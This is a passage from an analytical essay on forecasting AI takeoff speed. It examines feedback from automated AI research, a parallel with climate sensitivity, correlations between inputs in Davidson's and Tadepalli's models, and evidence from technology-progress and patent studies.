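| r = 1.5 (months) | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| r = 0.75 (months) | 6 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 24 |

The time per doubling halves every three doublings at r = 1.5 and doubles every three doublings at r = 0.75. At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take only 29 months in total, so the equation must stop being realistic before then. Covering 4 OOMs through software alone takes 13.3 doublings, or 2.3 years at r = 1.5, 6.6 years at r = 1 and 40 years at r = 0.75. More duplication (a lower λ) would make the doubling time change more gradually without moving the threshold.

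### Outcomes on either side of the threshold

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The central values Tadepalli lists include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision (from Davidson and Houlden), and 1.89 for language models. His own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Drawing r from a lognormal distribution with that median and interval splits the outcomes into two groups. If the first doubling takes six months and λ = 1, about 43% of draws cover the 4 OOMs in under four years, 36% take more than ten, and only 20% fall in between. The median is 5.1 years, but a fifth of draws take longer than 40. The middle half of takeoffs last between 2.5 and 25 years, compared with 3.1 to 4.8 years in the earlier model with a fixed distance and a correlation of 0.5.

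Tadepalli argues that a single r hides an important condition, because it assumes that enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. He separates efficiency, the research that AI can do per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Both of his ratios therefore have to exceed 1, and very fast software progress needs both to be high.

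The slow outcomes depend heavily on the assumption that compute stays fixed. Tadepalli assumes this because he thinks compute is unlikely to become part of the loop over a short period, but the assumption is less reasonable over 40 years. If compute grows by 0.574 OOM a year, as in the running example, and counts towards the distance, crossing 4 OOMs takes about 1.0 years at r = 1.5 and 2.3 years at r = 0.75. A very slow takeoff in this model therefore requires both weak returns and a halt in compute growth. The probability of both happening together depends on whether they share a cause.

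### How feedback makes the factors depend on each other

When AI does the research and r is below 1, software growth settles at r times the growth of research effort, and research effort grows with both software and compute:

g(software) = r × (g(software) + g(compute))

Solving for software growth gives

g(software) = g(compute) × r/(1 − r)

At r = 0.5, software improves by one OOM for every OOM of compute, and at r = 0.75 it improves by three. Unexpectedly fast growth in compute therefore speeds up software progress too, even if nothing else connects them.

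Suppose software growth also has its own shocks, independent of compute, with a standard deviation of 0.20 OOM before feedback. If compute growth is as uncertain as in the running example, the loop produces a correlation between software and compute growth of 0.37 at r = 0.5 and 0.51 at r = 0.75. A simulation that models the loop can therefore produce correlated growth factors even if it draws all its shocks independently. Adding a correlation to represent the same feedback would count it twice.

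AI progress can also feed back through chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. Besides improving software, AI could improve chip technology, so that each dollar buys more compute, and increase chip production. In Davidson's earlier framework, AI automation also speeds up hardware research and raises GDP, which increases spending on training.

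Each loop has a strength similar to r, namely how much its factor grows for each OOM of growth in effective compute. The strengths add up. If their total is f, and f is below 1, then

g(effective compute) = growth without feedback / (1 − f)

Loops can pass the threshold together even if none does alone. For example, a software loop of 0.75 and two chip loops of 0.15 each add up to 1.05, which is enough for acceleration.

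The strengths are uncertain, and they are probably correlated because AI that is good at research in general would strengthen all three loops. Suppose their means are 0.6 for software and 0.1 for each chip loop, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance that the total exceeds 1 is 21% if the strengths are independent, 27% with a correlation of 0.5 and 31% if they are comonotone.

Feedback can also produce tail dependence. If f might be very close to 1, the multiplier 1/(1 − f) has a power-law tail, and it scales the growth of software, chip technology and chip production together. Engelke and colleagues found a positive tail dependence coefficient for this kind of common multiplier. Automated research could therefore cause the shared boom that investment alone does not easily cause, though limits on growth would eventually weaken the effect.

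### The same formula in climate science

Climate scientists have argued over this formula for years. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, asked why estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had stayed so uncertain for three decades. Without feedbacks the warming would be about 1.2 °C. Clouds, water vapour and other processes amplify it:

warming = 1.2 °C / (1 − f)

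Roe and Baker gave f a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of climate models. The resulting distribution of warming is lopsided, with a median of 3.4 °C and 5th and 95th percentiles of 2.1 and 8.6 °C. An error in f has more effect the closer f is to 1. Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of warming.

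Hannart and colleagues accept the amplification but reject the conclusion about narrowing the range. Roe and Baker measured uncertainty about f by its standard deviation, but uncertainty about warming by the chance that it falls between 4.5 and 8 °C. That chance stays between 18% and 20% as the standard deviation of f goes from 0.10 to 0.20. The chance of landing in any fixed interval above the centre rises and then falls as a distribution spreads out, so it changes little near its peak. Measured by the interquartile range, uncertainty about warming shrinks roughly in proportion to uncertainty about f.

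Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, object to the formula because it keeps only the first term in an expansion of the climate's energy balance. That term vanishes as f approaches 1, where the formula predicts enormous warming. With the second term included, warming stays finite at f = 1 and most of the lopsidedness can disappear. They find extreme sensitivity only near tipping points, where the climate can switch from one stable state to another.

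How much this matters depends on the size of the second term. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, calculated it from published studies. They measured skew as the distance from the median to the 95th percentile divided by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median, which is 1 for a symmetric distribution. The ratio is 4.0 in Roe and Baker's model, and the largest second term in the studies lowers it to 2.8. Making the distribution symmetric would take a term 20 times as large. The criticism is correct about the mathematics near f = 1, but realistic corrections leave most of the skew in place.

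Roe and Armour also estimated warming without using feedback factors, by dividing observed warming by the net heating that caused it. The warming is fairly well known (0.76 ± 0.11 °C), but the heating is not (0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre). The data are consistent with almost no heating having caused the observed warming, which raises the score to 6.0. Takeoff times with a fixed distance and normally distributed speeds are skewed for the same reason. They score 2.3 with independent growth factors, 3.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.3 if the factors are comonotone.

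The parallel has one surprising limit. In the climate model, feedback skews the quantity of interest. In takeoff it skews the speed, and dividing by speed reverses the effect:

takeoff time = distance × (1 − f) / growth without feedback

Time is now proportional to 1 − f, so symmetric uncertainty about f gives symmetric uncertainty about time. Purely as an illustration, combining Roe and Baker's distribution for f with a distance of 4 OOMs and Davidson's average of 0.5 OOMs a year without AI's help gives a median takeoff of 2.8 years and a 90% interval of 1.1 to 4.5 years, even though the interval for speed is as lopsided as the one for warming. Feedback makes slow takeoffs less likely and fast ones more likely. The formula ignores the time growth takes to settle, and it fails once f reaches 1. The climate model excludes that case as physically impossible, but in models of AI research it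 represents an explosion.

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) later narrowed the climate estimate in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*. They put the 66% range at 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and at 2.3 to 4.5 °C under plausible changes to their assumptions. The range narrowed partly because scientists understood feedbacks better and partly because three lines of evidence, which Sherwood and colleagues judged to be largely independent, agreed. Estimates of r don't yet have comparable support, since most divide growth in software efficiency by growth in research inputs.

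### Limits on the fastest takeoffs

Genewein and colleagues note that growth whose rate keeps rising would, in theory, become infinite in a finite time. In practice, frictions slow it long before then, and the curve takes an S shape. They add that nobody knows when automated AI research would slow down in this way.

Compute for experiments could be one such friction. Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, and he says it can't show when a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent an explosion. Suppose research depends on thinking and experiments, with weights of 67% and 33%, and the number of experiments is fixed. The 67% is the share of research effort at OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to staff. Better software can then speed up research only through the thinking, so r must exceed 1/0.67, or about 1.5, for progress to accelerate.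 Under the distribution of r used above, the chance of this is 22%, compared with 56% for the original threshold. The threshold would be different if experiments were easier or harder to replace than these weights imply.

Training runs also take time. If no doubling could take less than a month, covering 4 OOMs would take 30 months instead of 28 at r = 1.5, and 23 months instead of 16 at r = 3. A minimum doubling time therefore slows the fastest takeoffs much more than moderately fast ones.

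The chip loops face longer delays because designing chips and building factories and data centres take time. If a better design took two years to reach working data centres, AI's improvements to chips could not affect a shorter takeoff. Very fast takeoffs would have to rely on software and existing chips, including any that developers could move from other work to the largest training run. Correlation between software and new chips would then contribute little to the fast tail. It could still lengthen the slow tail, because a long takeoff leaves time for weak investment in chips to reduce the supply of compute.

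Physical ceilings limit how far software and hardware can improve, no matter how fast they do so. Suppose algorithms could become at most 100 times (2 OOMs) as efficient as at the start of takeoff. If the distance is 4 OOMs, compute has to supply the other 2, which takes 3.5 years at the running example's rate even if software reaches its ceiling on the first day. If the distance is only 1.5 OOMs, the ceiling has no effect. With such a ceiling, the fastest takeoffs would be those with a short distance to cover, and their probability would depend largely on the forecaster's uncertainty about that distance.

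## How published AI forecasting models treat dependence

Forecasters can build dependence into a simulation by drawing inputs that tend to be high together, or by writing equations in which growth in one factor speeds up growth in another. Davidson does both in the Full Takeoff Model. Tadepalli draws every input independently, so any dependence in his results comes from his equations.

### What Davidson draws at random

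The random inputs to the Full Takeoff Model include the effective compute needed to train AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks), the gap between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AGI, the growth rates of several kinds of investment, and the returns to hardware and software research. At each time step, the program then calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, works out what share of tasks AI can automate, and uses that share to update the growth of software, FLOP per dollar and spending. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran 10,000 of these simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can try other inputs.

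For most inputs, Davidson picked a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fall on each side of the best guess, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. He also imposed correlations between inputs, of which he considers three the most important:

- Growth rates of investment in different areas, such as hardware research and software research, have a strong positive correlation.
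- The training requirement for AGI and the distance have a medium positive correlation. If AGI needs some unusually expensive kind of training, much weaker AI could probably automate 20% of tasks long before it arrives.
- The training requirement and investment growth have a medium correlation, with low requirements going with fast growth, because investment can grow faster from a low base.

The first source of dependence is shared capital, a common factor included directly in the inputs. It also correlates beliefs about growth rates that apply for much of a model run, and this kind of correlation matters most in long forecasts.

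All three correlations widen the range of takeoff times. Fast investment in one area comes with fast investment in the others, and a low training requirement tends to come with both a short distance and fast investment. Davidson thinks he set the correlations too high, "extremizing the tail outcomes".

His sampling has the opposite effect, because no input can fall outside its range. On a logarithmic scale, an input's 99th percentile is only 1.2 times as far from the best guess as its 90th, compared with 1.8 times for a normal distribution. Tail dependence can't have much effect when each factor's most extreme value is so close to its 90th percentile. In the running example, if the three growth rates had uniform distributions with the same standard deviations as before, effective compute could never grow faster than 55× a year, even if the factors were comonotone. With comonotone normal factors,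 it had a 0.9% chance of exceeding 100×.

The instructions for the code, in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, instead describe the conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, so one draw in ten would fall outside them. If the distribution were normal on a logarithmic scale, the 99th percentile would be 1.4 times as far from the best guess as the aggressive value. The difference between the two descriptions hardly affects the median takeoff, but it could noticeably change the one-in-a-hundred cases.

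Users of the code specify the dependence between inputs with rank correlations, which are calculated from the inputs' ranks instead of their values. This keeps a few enormous values from dominating the result, but a rank correlation doesn't determine the copula. For example, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 has a rank correlation of 0.48, close to the 0.5 of the earlier mixture of independent and comonotone factors, but all three factors are in their top 1% together nearly fourteen times as often under the mixture as under the Gaussian copula.

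It is hard to tell how much the investment correlations matter to Davidson's results. He tested each input by moving it from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others at their best guesses. The training requirement affected takeoff most, followed by the distance, and no investment growth rate was among the seven inputs he lists as most important. But testing inputs one at a time understates the combined effect of those that move together. If three investment growth rates have similar effects, a boom that raises all of them has about three times the effect of raising one.

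### Cheaper AGI and shorter takeoffs

The training requirement and the distance are correlated partly because a lower requirement puts a lower ceiling on the distance. Davidson doubts that a training run of 10^27 effective FLOP would produce AI able to perform 20% of tasks. If he is right, the distance from that level to AGI is at most 9 OOMs if AGI takes 10^36 FLOP, his median, and at most 4 if it takes 10^31.

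Davidson enforces a limit of this kind by rejecting draws that imply AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. For each rejected draw, he keeps the training requirement and redraws the other inputs. This lowers the median distance from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

Redrawing makes initially independent inputs dependent. Suppose AGI is equally likely to require 3 or 12 OOMs more than current training runs, and the distance is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 OOMs. If AGI requires only 3 more OOMs, a distance of 4 or 6 is impossible, so the model redraws until it gets 2. The average distance is then 2 OOMs for the low requirement and 4 for the high one, and the correlation between requirement and distance is about 0.65.

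A low requirement also raises the speed, because developers can still give the largest training run a bigger share of the world's AI chips. In 2023 Davidson estimated that this share could grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, but that only 1 or 2 would remain by 2030. Even without help from AI, developers could cross a distance of 2 orders of magnitude in two or three years, and about half of that progress would come from the larger share.

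Davidson reran the simulation with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile fell from 12.5 years to 6.1. The median date of full automation moved from 2043 to about 2034. Early AGI therefore tends to come with a fast takeoff in the model.

The relationship reverses if the training requirement is fixed. A longer distance then means weaker AI becomes useful sooner and has more time to help with research, so AGI arrives earlier but takeoff lasts longer. Someone who is confident about the training requirement but unsure about the distance should therefore expect a fast takeoff to come later. Davidson is very unsure about both, and in his simulations the uncertainty about the requirement has the larger effect on the relationship.

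### Dependence from the equations

Davidson's growth factors would tend to speed up together even if he drew every input independently. He assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate about 6% of tasks. Labour and capital for hardware research then grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour for software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run starts to roughly triple each year until it reaches a cap. If the wake-up comes late, all three factors stay slow for longer.

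Waking up normally happens before takeoff begins, since takeoff starts at 20% automation, so it probably does more to link the factors before takeoff than during it. Hardware also responds slowly to investment. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. If annual spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, cumulative spending still grows by only about 7% a year three years later. FLOP per dollar then grows at a continuous rate of 35% a year, compared with 25% at the start and 85% eventually. An investment boom that begins shortly before a three-year takeoff would therefore speed up hardware progress only a little before takeoff ends.

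Automation creates a much stronger link. The next table gives each quantity's median doubling time, in years, at various points before AI can automate all cognitive tasks.

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Hardware and software speed up almost together because the same AI systems work on both. But each column is a separate median, so the table doesn't show how often runs with unusually fast software also have unusually fast hardware.

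In Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, automation affects spending on training later than it affects hardware and software. Its effect on hardware and software becomes significant relative to growing human investment when AI has automated about a quarter of cognitive tasks, while its effect on spending becomes significant at about 45%. Automation raises spending by speeding up economic growth. If growth in world output rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. All three factors therefore boom together only in the second half of takeoff.

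Davidson imposes correlations on human investment, before automation adds to it, so he doesn't count the automation loop twice. A modeler who estimated correlations from the final growth curves, which already include automation's effect, and then applied them to the inputs would risk doing so.

Some of Davidson's other equations limit how much growth factors can boom together. Equipment does some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. If AI automated all cognitive work but the stock of equipment stayed the same, his "wild guess" is that hardware research would speed up about 100-fold and world output would rise about sixfold. In software research, the need for computing experiments imposes a similar limit.

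Research also becomes less productive as technology approaches its physical limits. The *Takeoff speeds report* models the returns to research as falling by a constant amount for every order of magnitude (OOM) of progress, reaching zero at the limit. Davidson estimates the current returns to software research at 1.25. With compute fixed and AI doing all the research, returns would fall to 1 once software had covered a fifth of the remaining OOMs, and acceleration would have stopped by then. Returns therefore fall sooner in a run that makes very fast progress early.

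Davidson's model omits the negative link between spending and hardware because he measures investment in real terms. He uses growth in spending to mean growth in the number of chips, and growth in FLOP per dollar to mean growth in the performance of each chip. If higher demand doubled chip prices and nothing else changed, neither factor would change. In dollars, spending would double and FLOP per dollar would halve, so their product would be the same under either measure. The simplification causes errors only if someone mixes the two measures, for example by entering the growth of companies' AI budgets without subtracting the rise in chip prices.

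### The shape of Davidson's tails

The next table gives Davidson's takeoff times in years. The first two columns of results come from the simulation and include only runs that reach full automation before 2100. The last column gives his own view after allowing for what the model leaves out.

| Percentile | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research and development | Davidson's view, whole economy |
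|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.9 | not given |
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |
| 99th | 28 | 30.7 | not given |

For the whole economy, the 1st percentile is about a tenth of the median and the 99th is about ten times the median. The 99th percentile is 93 times the 1st, compared with 27 times in the earlier calculation that used a correlation of −0.5 between distance and speed and 0.5 between the growth factors. Davidson also varies the training requirement, the returns to research and the effects of automation, so dependence may not account for most of the difference.

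The simulation's tails are wide but not heavy. A lognormal distribution with the same median and 90th percentile has a 99th percentile of about 41 years, well above the simulation's 28. On the fast side, a lognormal fitted to the median and 10th percentile has a 1st percentile of 0.28 years, almost exactly the simulation's value.

The 2100 cut-off makes the slow tail thinner than it should be. At least a tenth of runs don't reach full automation by then, mostly runs in which AGI is hard to train, which also tend to have slow takeoffs. If a tenth of runs missed the cut-off and all of them had takeoffs longer than 12.5 years, the chance of a takeoff that long would be 19% instead of 10%.

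The choice of milestones affects the odds of a very fast takeoff more than any plausible change in the correlation between growth factors would. With milestones based on tasks in the whole economy, the chance of a takeoff in under a year is between 10% and 20%. With milestones based on tasks in AI research and development, it is slightly above 1%. In some runs of the simulation, AI research is easier to automate than other work. In those runs, AI has already automated much of AI research before it automates 20% of tasks in the whole economy, so takeoff in research starts earlier and takes longer.

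Davidson's own probabilities have wider tails than his simulation, even though he believes he overstated the correlations. He adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He puts the chance of a large jump around human level at about 6%. He also generally expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than the simulation does, because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks. A jump would have a similar effect to a rare regime in which every growth factor surges at once, but it wouldn't require the factors to be correlated.

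### Davidson's inputs against later data

Davidson published his forecasts in June 2023, and later estimates are higher than his for all three growth factors. He expected software efficiency to double about every 2.2 years once investors recognized AI's potential, or 1.36× a year, while the running example uses 3×. He expected FLOP per dollar to double about every three years at first, or 1.26× a year, while Epoch AI now estimates 1.49×. He expected worldwide spending on AI compute to double every three years. The four largest cloud companies' capital investment, only part of which buys chips, has recently grown fast enough to double in 14 months.

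Raising only the software and hardware growth rates would halve the takeoff time in Davidson's simplified calculation. There, developers cover 1 OOM by using a larger share of the world's chips and the other 3 at about 0.4 OOMs a year, which takes about 8 years. The running example's software and hardware rates raise that pace to about 0.8 OOMs a year, so the 3 OOMs take less than 4 years. The full simulation would probably change proportionally less, because automation already shortens its takeoffs.

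The comparison isn't entirely fair to Davidson. He knew that measured software efficiency in particular fields was doubling every one to two years, but he chose a slower rate because algorithms for training AGI might improve more slowly. Nobody can yet check whether they do. Still, all three rates turned out higher than he assumed, as one would expect if an investment boom raised all three. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only one boom and three independent errors would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time.

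### Tadepalli's shared denominator

In Tadepalli's model, AI research keeps accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers only if two ratios both exceed 1:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth / staff growth

capability returns = (k × s × horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × staff growth)

Horizon growth is the yearly growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and s is the part of it that comes from software. k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. At Tadepalli's central value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The last input, σ, measures how easily researchers can replace one task with another. Growth in research staff is the only input that the two ratios share.

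Given the spreads of the inputs, staff growth contributes about 0.029 to the variance of each ratio on a natural-log scale. The total variance is about 0.19 for efficiency returns and 0.46 for capability returns. The shared 0.029 is the covariance, and dividing it by the square root of 0.19 × 0.46 gives a correlation of about 0.1.

A correlation that small barely changes how often both ratios exceed 1. Both do in 49% of draws, compared with 47.6% if they were independent. Even much stronger dependence would have little effect, because capability returns are usually above 1. Both ratios would exceed 1 in about 52% of draws if their correlation were 0.5, and in 56% if they were comonotone, because every draw that met the efficiency condition would then also meet the capability condition.

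The shared denominator matters a little more in the tail. Both ratios exceed 2.21 in 2.5% of draws, compared with about 2.1% if they were independent. The shared denominator therefore makes this outcome about a sixth more likely, while it makes both ratios exceeding 1 about 3% more likely.

The effect would be larger if staff growth were less certain. Tadepalli lets it vary only from 0.64 to 1.15 natural-log points a year, or from 1.9× to 3.2×. Whitfill and colleagues' figure for OpenAI, 0.47 points or 1.6× a year, is below that range. At 0.47 points, both ratios would be almost twice as high and would exceed 1 in roughly nine draws out of ten. A shared input that adds very little correlation within its assumed range can still change the forecast substantially if that range is wrong.

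Tadepalli assumes that the inputs come from unrelated data sources, which isn't quite true of the capability inputs. He estimates k from the human completion times of 96 tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons, and takes horizon growth from the same tasks. The software share comes from Whitfill and colleagues' attempt to explain growth in time horizons. An unrepresentative set of tasks could therefore distort several inputs at once. But even a perfect correlation between k and horizon growth would only lower the share of draws with capability returns above 1 from 85% to about 83%, because horizon growth has a narrow range.

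The two conditions could also share a cause that Tadepalli leaves out by drawing the inputs independently. If algorithms have improved faster than he thinks, efficiency growth and the software share of horizon growth should both be higher. A correlation of 0.5 between those two inputs would raise the correlation between the ratios from 0.1 to about 0.26, and both ratios would then exceed 1 in about 50% of draws instead of 49%.

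The ranges of the inputs have more influence than their correlations. With every input at its central value, capability returns are 3.45, but the simulated median is only 2.01 because several of the ranges extend much further towards low returns than towards high ones. The range for σ, for example, runs from 0 to 0.83 around a central value of 0.61. If the simulated distribution of capability returns were centred on 3.45 with the same spread, both ratios would exceed 1 in about 54% of draws.

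Tadepalli warns that 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He also points out that his growth rates cover different periods: the staff growth rate comes largely from the years since late 2022, while the main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025. If staff growth and efficiency growth rose and fell together, dividing efficiency growth from one period by staff growth from another could give a ratio that held in neither period.

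### Models that share equations and inputs

Davidson and Houlden's model of software research assumes that AI has fully automated AI research. Whether progress then accelerates depends only on whether one ratio, the returns to software research, is above 1. Tadepalli lists their central estimate as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The range is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Spreading the probability evenly over it on that scale would give a 58% chance of returns above 1, and treating it as a 95% interval of a lognormal distribution would give about 63%.

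The model has only one ratio, so it has no dependence between efficiency and capability to specify. Adding Tadepalli's capability condition would lower the chance of acceleration. If 58% of draws met the efficiency condition and 85% independently met the capability condition, 49% would meet both, the same share as in Tadepalli's simulation.

According to Tadepalli, the takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, also uses a single measure of research effort. The forecast gives a prominent role to AI with better research judgement, sometimes called research taste, than any human. Tadepalli's model treats AI that surpasses people at choosing research directions only as an efficiency gain on that one task. If good judgement instead improved every kind of research, it would raise several growth rates at once, a common factor that his simulation would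 not include.

GATE, Epoch AI's model of the wider economy, creates dependence through its single planner, since a change in the expected payoff from AI affects every kind of investment at once. Drawing the planner's choices at random would make little sense, because they follow from the other inputs. To add a funding crisis, a user would have to change the planner's budget or expected returns, and the model would then calculate how far each factor falls.

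These models also depend on one another. Tadepalli takes his central value for σ from GATE, along with its upper limit of 0.83. He notes that models of AI-driven growth, including Davidson's, set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. Davidson takes his distribution for the training requirement from Bio Anchors, an earlier framework that used comparisons with biology to forecast the arrival of AGI. His median date for AGI is 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors, but an error in the shared distribution would affect both dates.

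Agreement between such forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. If four models had equally large and independent errors, averaging their forecasts would halve the standard deviation of the error. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce the standard deviation by only about a fifth.

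## What studies of technology and economic growth have found

Forecasters of AI choose the correlations between its growth factors largely by judgement because the data on those factors cover few years. Other technologies have longer records, and economists have more than a century of data on national growth. Researchers have used these records to measure how forecast errors build up and, less often, whether separate lines of progress speed up and slow down together.

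### Fast progress is harder to predict

Farmer and Lafond, whose formula separates yearly shocks from error about the trend, also found that the fastest-improving of their 53 technologies were the least predictable. If a technology's cost falls by μ natural-log points a year, the standard deviation of its yearly shocks is roughly

K = 0.02 + 0.76μ

This line accounts for 87% of the variation in K. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect the relationship. They suggest that investors may accept more risk in exchange for faster progress, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

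The line implies yearly shocks of about 0.14 OOM for hardware that improves 1.5× a year and about 0.37 OOM for algorithms that improve 3× a year. A second curve, which Farmer and Lafond fitted to the logarithms of μ and K, gives 0.11 and 0.24. If part of each shock carries over into the next year, as it did in their data, shocks alone would give algorithmic progress a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.6 OOMs after ten years. That is smaller than the 2.0 OOMs from not knowing the constant rate in the running example, but still substantial.

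The estimate for algorithms is an extrapolation. The fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3× a year, and most of the 53 technologies improved by less than 10% a year. The relationship also comes from comparing different technologies, so the data can't confirm that it holds across different possible growth rates of the same technology. If it did, faster progress would come with larger shocks, and the fast tail would stretch further than the slow one.

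Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors were larger than independent shocks would produce, and heavy-tailed shocks don't explain the difference. When they simulated shocks from Student t distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom, the errors increased mostly in short-range forecasts, but the actual errors were also larger than expected at long range.

Farmer and Lafond's evidence concerns the tails of each technology's forecast errors separately. They pooled the errors from all 53 technologies into one distribution, which would look much the same on average whether or not the technologies had their bad years together. They removed series that were too similar to one another and simulated each technology on its own to estimate how much sampling error to expect. They didn't measure correlation between technologies or test for tail dependence.

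When Farmer and Lafond estimated the chance that solar panels would become cheaper than a hypothetical competitor, they assumed that the two prices were independent. The competitor's price starts at a third of the 2013 price of solar panels and stays constant on average. If it is as volatile as the price of solar panels, their formulas give solar a 71% chance of being cheaper after 20 years. A correlation of 0.5 between shocks to the two prices would raise this to 78%.

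Correlation between the two technologies' prices makes the winner of this race easier to predict, because a shock that affects both prices hardly changes the gap between them. The same shock would count twice in a product of growth factors. Evidence that technologies improve together should therefore make a forecast of which will be ahead more certain and a forecast of their combined progress less certain.

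### Costs that fall with production

Chips may get cheaper because time passes or because manufacturers gain experience. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared these explanations for 51 of the same technologies. Under the first, a generalised Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under the second, Wright's law, they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, which is about 23% for solar panels.

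Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on past data in the same way as Farmer and Lafond. Wright's law performed only slightly better, even though it had the advantage of using the actual future production figures. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The expected squared error for Wright's law, before allowing for shocks that carry over, is

σ² × (τ + (future growth in experience)² / sum of squared past yearly growth in experience)

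where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and experience is the logarithm of cumulative production. If experience grows at the same rate every year, this becomes Farmer and Lafond's formula. Experience does grow smoothly for most of these products, because adding up many years of production averages out its ups and downs. Forecasters therefore gain little from knowing production instead of the date.

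Lafond and colleagues found that less of each shock carried over from one period to the next than in Farmer and Lafond's best-fitting model. The carry-over parameter averaged 0.19 after they dropped nine unreliable estimates, compared with Farmer and Lafond's value of 0.63. At long horizons, a value of 0.19 makes squared forecast errors about 37% larger than they would be with independent shocks, while 0.63 makes them 90% larger. Other ways of fitting the parameter suggested a value of about 0.4, which would make them 69% larger.

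Wright's law would also make hardware price-performance depend on spending. In the running example, compute grows by 0.574 OOM a year and price-performance by 0.176. If chip production grows in step with compute, each additional OOM of production cuts the price by 0.176/0.574, or about 0.31 OOM, compared with 0.38 for solar panels. An additional OOM of spending would then eventually buy about 1.44 OOMs of compute, because the extra production would make chips cheaper.

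If spending grew one standard deviation (0.15 OOM a year) faster than its median, price-performance would grow 0.066 OOM a year faster, which is more than hardware's standard deviation of 0.05 in the running example. The standard deviation of compute growth would rise from 0.158 to at least 0.216, which is higher than it would be if hardware and spending were comonotone with their original standard deviations.

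This calculation assumes that higher production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this, and lower prices may cause higher production. Smooth growth makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. A model in which hardware progress is independent of spending could fit the history of chip prices as well as one in which it depends heavily on spending.

The study also doesn't establish whether different technologies improve together, because Lafond and colleagues chose their series to minimise the correlations between them. That choice suits a test of forecasting methods but removes much of the evidence on shared progress. They didn't test for tail dependence.

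### Do linked technologies improve together?

The most direct evidence of shared progress comes from patents. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) sorted 9.83 million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017 into about 650 technological domains and used more than 91 million citations to trace which domains relied on which others. They then compared each domain's growth in patents with the average growth in the other domains it cited, giving more weight to those it cited most.

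A domain's growth was clearly positively correlated with growth in the domains it cited. To test whether this was a coincidence, Pichler and colleagues randomly reassigned the citation links 1,000 times, and the correlation fell to around zero. The real correlation was stronger over ten years than over one, and it tended to strengthen over the decades. A nationwide surge in patenting alone couldn't produce this pattern, because it would raise growth in linked and unlinked domains alike.

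Some of the correlation could arise because the patent office can assign one patent to several domains, which raises the count in each. Pichler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only each patent's main class under an older classification, and still found a strong positive relationship.

They explain the pattern with a model in which researchers build on knowledge from their own domain and from others. In the long run, growth in domain i is

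g_i = (a_i + β × the sum of W_ij g_j over the other domains) / (1 − βW_ii)

Here a_i is the contribution from growth in domain i's own research effort. W_ij is the share of domain i's citations that go to domain j, and W_ii is the share that stay within domain i. The parameter β measures how strongly new knowledge depends on existing knowledge.

Pichler and colleagues illustrate the model with two technologies that each draw half their knowledge from the other, with β = 0.5. Research effort grows by 2% a year in the first technology and 5% in the second. Without the link, knowledge would grow at those rates, but the link brings them closer, to 2.75% and 4.25%. If research effort in the first technology grew by 4% a year instead, its knowledge would grow by 4.25% and the second technology's would speed up to 4.75%.

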